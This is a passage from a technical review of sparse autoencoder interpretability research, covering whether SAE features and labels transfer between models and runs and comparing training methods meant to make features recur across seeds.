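$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \lVert BO - A \rVert_F = UV^\top, \quad \text{where } B^\top A = U \Sigma V^\top$$

and the second equation is the singular value decomposition. When McCann rotated the second model's activations by $R$ and applied the same SAE again, the explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

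The rotations were also as large as random ones. In $d$ dimensions, a random rotation is typically a distance of $\sqrt{2d}$ from the identity, which is 32.0 for Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions. The average distance in the experiment was 31.99. Knowing what a direction means in one model is therefore almost no help in predicting what the same direction means in another.

### How a high decoder cosine can mislead

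McCann also trained separate SAEs on the models and compared their decoder directions without any rotation. At the intermediate layers of Pythia-70M, the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. An SAE from one model couldn't reconstruct the activations of another, but someone who looked only at decoder cosine would conclude that the models had learned almost the same features.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose model A represents French at 0° and code at 90°, while model B represents French at 90° and code at 180°. SAEs for both models have a feature at 90°, and the cosine between these features is 1, but A's represents code and B's represents French. If we apply A's SAE to B, French text activates the code feature.

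But such coincidences should be rare in 512 dimensions. If the models differ by a random rotation, their SAEs' decoder directions should too. The best match among 4,096 candidates would then typically have a cosine of about 0.16, so the 0.91 needs another explanation.

The most obvious possible explanation for the matching decoders is that the SAEs started from the same weights. McCann doesn't state whether they did, and used only 65,536 token activations per model to train and evaluate the Pythia SAEs. If the starting weights were the same, the decoders could match because training had hardly changed them. Training SAEs from independent starts and comparing their decoder directions after applying $R$ would test whether the features agree up to a rotation, but McCann doesn't report this comparison.

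The improvement in reconstruction is also weaker evidence that features transfer than it seems. In a control on the tiny transformer, SAEs reached an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 on Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A rotation could therefore restore reconstruction by aligning the directions in which activations vary most, even if individual features don't keep their meanings.

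A more direct test is whether a feature fires on the same tokens in both models. Rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's activations in two Pythia models from less than 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. Only 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5 after rotation, so many labels would still transfer poorly.

McCann also tested steering by applying three vectors from one Pythia model to others without rotating them. The vectors changed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the test measured only the size of the change, so it doesn't show that the effect reversed. In an accompanying post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann predicts that rotation will improve steering but leaves this for future work to test.

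The same problem can arise during a single training run. An SAE trained on an early checkpoint of one Pythia model had an explained variance of −0.86 on the final checkpoint, which rose to 0.73 after rotation. This result covers only one pair of checkpoints at one layer, but it suggests that an SAE may no longer work after its model has been trained for much longer.

Configuration-specific features can't have caused the failures without rotation, because the test used a single SAE for both models. It is unclear whether they explain the low correlations that remained after rotation. The rotation problem doesn't affect comparisons between SAEs trained on the same layer of the same network, because those SAEs share one set of coordinates.

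### One dictionary for several models

Another approach is to train one dictionary for several models from the start. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four base models with about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature number, such as 411, is meant to represent the same concept in all four.

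The models split text into tokens differently, so the method first finds points where all of them have processed the same text. Each encoder then scores every feature, and the method scales the four sets of scores to the same length and adds them up. The features with the highest totals become active in every model. In half of the training steps, the method selects features using only one randomly chosen model's scores, so that the SAE also works when only one model is available. The loss trains each decoder to reconstruct its own model's activations, including from the other models' feature activations.

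When only one model selected the features, the shared SAE had an average explained variance of 0.803, compared with 0.831 for separate SAEs. The shared SAE's feature activations were 1.8 times as correlated across models as those of separate SAEs whose features were matched after training. The training loss directly encourages this agreement, so the correlation doesn't show that the models would have developed the same features independently.

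Label transfer is a better test because the loss doesn't include labels. Ognev and colleagues generated one label for each feature and scored how well it fitted the feature in each model. They kept the 17% of tested features whose label reached a clarity score of at least 0.9 in at least one model. These labels averaged 0.85 for clarity across models. If this average includes the models in which the labels qualified, clarity in the others is somewhat lower.

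Labels that are clear in one model therefore tend to remain useful in the others, but most features never get a clear one. Separate SAEs were similar, with 4% to 10% of features getting a clear label under the same procedure.

Scores for how strongly a feature influences the output were less consistent, with an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. A shared label is therefore not enough to predict what an intervention will do.

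Ognev and colleagues also added models later by training only a new encoder and decoder for each while keeping the shared dictionary fixed. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the chat version of one of the original models, reconstruction was as good as with the model's own SAE. Six features they had identified in advance were active in the same contexts in the added models as in the original ones.

SharedSAE avoids the need to match dictionaries, so its results don't show whether configuration-specific features would have prevented labels from transferring between separate SAEs. Training the shared dictionary with three seeds gave nearly identical reconstruction quality, but the three dictionaries may still contain different features, so a team that retrains a SharedSAE from scratch may have to label it again.

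### Reusing the explainer instead of the labels

If labels can't be carried over, producing new ones with little compute may be enough. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write a label from a feature's decoder direction alone, without any text that activates the feature.

They add the direction to the model's own activations at one layer while the model reads a fixed prompt asking for an explanation:

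$$h' = h + \alpha\, \bar{n}\, \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations at the positions they change, and $\alpha$, normally 0.2, sets the strength. They then fine-tune the later layers to produce the feature's existing label. They trained their main explainer, based on Gemma 3 27B, on 48,000 of the roughly 262,000 features in an SAE.

They tested it on other features of that SAE and on a second SAE for the same layer, with about 65,000 features. The table shows how often a language model judged the new label to agree with the existing one.

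| Test features | SAE used in training | New SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Random, standard quality filter | 52.3% | 64.4% |
| Random, strict quality filter | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Low-numbered, strict quality filter | 80.5% | 56.5% |

The same language model scored under 3% on the training SAE without fine-tuning, so the skill does carry over to the new dictionary. Scores were higher except on the low-numbered features, which the SAEs' training method prioritises. Each SAE has its own test features, so the differences in score may partly reflect how hard those features are to label.

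The explainer also labelled features from smaller Gemma 3 models, using an affine map between models. For the 1B model, it did slightly better than an explainer trained on that model's own features, with 18.2% against 17.6% agreement under the standard filter. For the 4B model, it did worse, with 32.8% against 37.6%.

Agreement with an existing label doesn't prove that either label is right. The explainer also doesn't use the encoder, which helps determine when a feature fires. A team should still check the labels against text that activates the features.

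The explainer doesn't need a feature to have a counterpart, so it could in principle label configuration-specific features as well as shared ones. Meng and colleagues didn't report accuracy separately for the two groups. Many features in the new SAE may closely resemble ones in the explainer's training set. Comparing accuracy on those features with accuracy on the rest would show whether the explainer also works on features unlike those it was trained on.

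## Training autoencoders whose features recur

A smaller dictionary, longer training or an L1 penalty often raises agreement between runs, so a team whose SAE features rarely recur can try these ordinary settings first. Researchers have also proposed new ways to build and train SAEs, but their gains may not matter for transfer. If the runs shared starting weights, the agreement may come from that set-up, as it did for archetypal SAEs. If a study measured only cosine similarity, its results don't show that labels or interventions carry over.

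| Method | What it changes | Independent starts? | Measure of agreement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled dictionary | Combines recurrent features from several SAEs | Yes, for the source SAEs | Decoder cosine | Several training runs |
| Distilled Matryoshka SAE | Reuses the encoder directions of a small core | No, for the core | Repeated selection of features | Seven runs before the final one |
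| Aligned training | Links each feature's encoder to its decoder | Yes | Decoder cosine | Almost none |
| Weight penalty | Penalises large weights | Yes | Encoder and decoder cosine | About 90% of the features |
| Ordered SAE | Ranks the features | Yes, in the main tests | Decoder cosine | More computation, slightly worse reconstruction |
| FaithfulSAE | Trains on text from the model itself | Yes | Decoder cosine | Generating the text |
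| ConSDL | Optimises the activations for each input | Yes | Decoder cosine and activation correlation | About ten times the training computation |

No published study seems to have taken a label or an intervention from one of these SAEs and tested it on the matched feature in another.

### Pooling features from several runs

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs for GPT-2 from features that several runs had in common:

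1. Train several TopK SAEs with different starting weights.
2. Go through their features one by one, adding each to a pool unless the pool already contains a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7.
3. Estimate how often each pooled feature reappears across the runs.
4. Put the 16,384 most recurrent features into a new SAE and train it on about 2 million more tokens.

Each source SAE had already trained on a billion tokens, so nearly all of the cost lies in the source runs.

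The selection in step 4 is needed because the pool includes each recurrent feature only once but includes the unstable features from every run. About 10% of the features in these SAEs, or 1,600 per run, were unstable, so ten runs would add 16,000 unstable features to the pool, almost enough to fill the new dictionary.

After the brief tuning, the SAE built from the most recurrent features explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the least recurrent features did worse than a randomly initialized SAE trained on the same 2 million tokens. Other scores changed little.

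| Score | Ordinary TopK SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of single-feature classifiers | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Affecting one class without the others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

A few source SAEs are enough to make most of the selected features recurrent, but tuning undid some of this gain. In one example, every selected feature had a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3 before tuning, and some fell below that afterwards. Some less recurrent directions seem to improve reconstruction, so longer tuning might make the dictionary less stable.

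The reappearance probabilities measure how often a pooled feature has a counterpart in ordinary SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues don't report how well two pooled SAEs from separate sets of runs agree. The label scores apply within one SAE, so they don't show that labels carry over to other SAEs.

Pooling is a poor way to find rare behaviours, because rare features tend to recur less often and the selection would discard many of them. The whole pool may be more useful for this than the final dictionary.

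### Reusing a small core

A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of features, each trained to reconstruct the activations without the features outside it. The smallest group therefore has to learn broadly useful features. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) used this design in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* to find a core of features that they could carry from one SAE to the next. The paper's 2026 conference version is titled *Iterative Distillation for Feature-Consistent Sparse Autoencoders*.

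After each training run, they score every feature in the smallest group by

$$\lvert f_j(x)\; g(x) \cdot d_j \rvert$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the network's next-token loss with respect to the activation. Removing the feature would change the reconstruction by $-f_j(x)\,d_j$, so the score estimates how much the loss would change. They take the 99th percentile of each feature's scores over many tokens, then keep the smallest set of features that accounts for 90% of the total.

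The next SAE starts with the encoder directions of these core features, which stay fixed during training. Its decoder, biases and other features are reinitialized. Martin-Linares and Ling repeated this for seven cycles on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 features per SAE. The cores selected after the last two cycles shared 197 features, about 0.3% of the dictionary. New SAEs that reused this core did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several tests from SAEBench, a standard set of evaluations.

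The SAEs agree on the core's encoder directions because every new SAE is given the same ones. The selection also favours features already in the core, since they take part in every reconstruction and are exempt from the sparsity limit during the cycles. Their survival is therefore weak evidence that something in the network distinguishes these 197 features. Running the whole procedure from a different first SAE and comparing the two cores would be a better test.

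A fixed core could still help a team that retrains often. Labels for the core features should mostly carry over, although the new biases can change which inputs activate a feature. Steering results are less likely to carry over because each SAE relearns the decoder directions.

### Linking the encoder and the decoder

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require every feature to satisfy

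$$e_i \cdot d_i = 1$$

The reason is easiest to see when an activation consists of a single feature with strength $a$. Without a bias, the encoder's raw score is $a\,(e_i \cdot d_i)$, which equals $a$ only if the product is 1. To enforce this, they train an unrestricted vector $z_i$ and compute the encoder direction from it:

$$e_i = z_i + \frac{1 - z_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\, d_i$$

The correction changes only the part of $z_i$ that lies along $d_i$, so the encoder can still tilt away from neighbouring features. In the earlier example with decoder directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the encoder direction $(1, -0.75)$ meets the condition for the first feature and gives the second a score of 0. If the encoder had to equal the decoder, that score would be 0.6. This may be why SAEs with identical encoder and decoder directions reconstructed activations worse in Brzozowski and Chung's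 tests.

Aligned training improved reconstruction at equal sparsity on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and adds no settings to tune. In ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features, it cut the share of dead features from about 20% to almost zero. With about 65,000 features, it also made spurious correlations easier to remove on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, it did so only above about 110 active features per token.

Brzozowski and Chung measured stability by comparing the decoders of SAEs trained from different seeds on Gemma-2-2B. The decoders of the aligned SAEs were closer to each other than those of the standard SAEs. This difference appeared early in training, so a shared starting point is unlikely to explain it.

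However, fewer dead features could explain part of the gain, because dead features lower the average similarity. Brzozowski and Chung don't report agreement for live features separately. The method takes little extra computation, so a team can easily check this on its own SAEs.

### Penalising large weights

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook added this term to the training loss:

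$$\lambda_w \left( \lVert W_{\text{enc}} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2 \right)$$

Their decoder directions have a fixed length of one, so the penalty affects only the encoder. Features that contribute little to the reconstruction shrink until they die. On Pythia-70M, the remaining features were much more likely to recur, but they made up only about a tenth of the dictionary.

Jedryszek and Crook also tested steering. They sampled 300 live features from an ordinary SAE and 300 from a penalised one, and had a language model describe each one. They then added each described feature's decoder direction while Pythia-70M generated text from three prompts. GPT-5.1 compared the steered and unsteered texts against the description, and a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 counted as a success.

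The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE (57 of 900 texts) and 13.0% for the penalised one (72 of 555). The second total is smaller because only 185 of the 300 penalised features received a usable description. If the other 115 had counted as failures, the rate would have been 8.0%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The improvement therefore applies only to the surviving features that a team can describe.

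The steering test used features from each SAE separately, so it doesn't show that a feature's counterpart from another seed has the same effect.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer features, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features might learn similar ones, but they didn't train one. Smaller dictionaries usually share a larger fraction of their features, so this simpler option is worth trying first.

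### Ranking the features

Matryoshka SAEs distinguish between groups of features, but the order within a group is arbitrary. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend the idea to individual features. If $\hat{x}_\ell$ is the reconstruction from the first $\ell$ features, their loss is

$$\sum_{\ell} p_\ell\, \lVert x - \hat{x}_\ell \rVert^2$$

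where the weights $p_\ell$ add up to one. The first feature contributes to every term and the last to only one, so training puts the most useful features first. Similar features in two runs should then have similar numbers.

Wang and colleagues' theorem that this loss recovers the true features in order of frequency doesn't hold as stated. Suppose only one of two perpendicular features is active on each input. One appears in 60% of inputs with strength 1, and the other in 40% with strength 10. The loss is lower with the stronger feature first, even though it is rarer. The theorem would need at least another condition on the features' strengths.

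On synthetic data with 100 true features, the ordered SAEs had an average similarity of 0.66 between seeds, compared with 0.57 for ordinary TopK SAEs. Their similarity to the true features was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for the TopK SAEs.

Results on language models were mixed. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 features on Gemma-2-2B from nine seeds. The highest-ranked features agreed across seeds more than those in Matryoshka SAEs, but lower-ranked features agreed so much less that the average over the whole dictionary was lower. Against one type of Matryoshka SAE, the advantage disappeared between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features. On Pythia-70M, it disappeared after about 128.

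Wang and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on two different corpora. With different seeds, agreement was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower than on a single corpus. With the same seed, the average similarity reached 0.8 and the features were in almost the same order. The researchers suspect that the later features had barely moved from their starting weights.

Ordered SAEs may suit work that needs only a few hundred general features. They take more computation to train, and their reconstruction on Gemma-2-2B was slightly worse.

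### Training on the model's own text

*FaithfulSAE* starts from the idea that an SAE becomes unstable when its training text is unlike anything the language model has learned. Cho and colleagues therefore had each model generate the training text from only a start-of-document marker. Most models generated about 100 million tokens.

On Pythia-2.8B, 29% of features matched between two seeds when the SAEs were trained on the model's own text, compared with 13% to 22% when they were trained on three datasets of instructions and answers. On Pythia-1.4B, the match rate was 71% with the model's own text, but it was also 71% with two of the three instruction datasets.

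Ordinary web text usually did even better. The table shows the percentage of features that matched between seeds, using one-to-one matching on decoder directions with a threshold of 0.7.

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
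| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Each setting has only two seeds, so the smaller differences mean little, but nothing in the table suggests that generated text makes features more stable. It may have other benefits, since SAEs trained on it gave the most accurate classifiers in 12 of 18 comparisons with SAEs trained on web text. A team that cares mainly about recurrence can use a broad web corpus instead of generating text.

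### Optimising the activations for each input

An SAE's encoder has to estimate all feature activations in a single step, and its errors affect what the decoder learns. Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), which Choi and colleagues propose in *Beyond SAEs*, replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input:

$$\min_{a \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Da - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

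Here $D$ is the dictionary and $a$ contains the feature activations. The method solves this approximately in 30 steps. It then adjusts the nonzero activations without the L1 penalty, because the penalty makes them too small. Finally, it updates the dictionary while discouraging features that are active together from pointing in similar directions.

Choi and colleagues varied both the starting weights and the data order between seeds. They compared ConSDL with six kinds of SAE on two vision models and two language models, and averaged the results over three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels.

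| Model | Decoder cosine, ConSDL | Decoder cosine, best SAE | Activation correlation, ConSDL | Activation correlation, best SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (vision) | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| DINOv2 (vision) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Of the seven methods, this one provides the best evidence that labels might carry over, because its activation correlations show whether matched features fire on the same inputs. The gain is clear on three models but negligible on Pythia-160M, where an ordinary ReLU SAE did almost as well. In most tests, classifiers based on one or five of the method's features were about as accurate as those based on features from the best SAEs.

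Interventions may still not transfer reliably. In Li's ablation experiments, a pair of features could pass the layer rule only if its decoder cosine times its activation cosine was at least 0.866. Activation correlation is usually close to activation cosine for sparse features, and even on GPT-2, ConSDL's average decoder cosine times its average activation correlation is only 0.72. Many individual pairs may exceed the threshold, but a team would have to test them.

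An ablation study shows that near-duplicate features raise the decoder cosine when the penalty on similar features is removed. Without the penalty, the largest dictionaries on Pythia-160M scored 0.84, but more than 3,000 of the 12,288 features were near-duplicates. Removing the duplicates lowered the score to 0.79. The full method scored 0.81 with no duplicates. Studies that report high agreement should therefore also report how many features are redundant.

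ConSDL's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. For the largest dictionaries on Pythia-160M, training took about 10 times as long per token as for a TopK SAE, and computing the activations after training took about 22 times as long. Choi and colleagues haven't tested ConSDL on models with billions of parameters. Extracting a single feature for use as a classifier is also harder, because the feature's activation depends on the whole dictionary.

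### One SAE, several SAEs or a subspace

**One SAE is enough** if the finding concerns a fixed network and the team can keep the SAE. A classifier needs to be tested on new text, and an intervention on the network's output, but neither requires a second SAE. Publishing the SAE's weights lets others use the same feature even if it would never recur in another SAE. One SAE is also enough for generating hypotheses from features, if the team then tests each hypothesis in another way.

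**Several SAEs are necessary** if the claim is that the network itself treats a concept as a unit, or if the result must hold after retraining. They also help in a search for rare concepts, since each run may find features that are absent from the others. The extra runs can be quick for small models. Brzozowski and Chung trained an SAE on 50 million tokens in about 13 minutes on one GPU, so four more would take less than an hour. Larger SAEs and longer training take far more time.

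A team can then look for the feature's counterpart in each run, test the label on the text that activates the counterpart, and repeat any ablation using the counterpart. If the team expects to retrain often, a pooled dictionary or a fixed core could reduce relabelling.

**A subspace is the better unit to report** if no single feature recurs but a group of features for the same concept covers the same directions in every run. The team can collect the group's decoder directions in one run and find the $r$ axes that capture most of their length. If $U$ contains these axes as columns, removing the subspace changes an activation to

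$$x' = x - UU^\top (x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation. The team should then find the axes separately in another run and check that removing them has nearly the same effect on the output. The axes from the first run should also capture much more of the second group's squared length than a random subspace would.

Removing a subspace to study a concept works only if the subspace is small and specific to that concept. The unstable features of a GPT-2 SAE together span most of the model's dimensions. Removing that many dimensions would disrupt much of what the network does, so we would learn little about any one concept.
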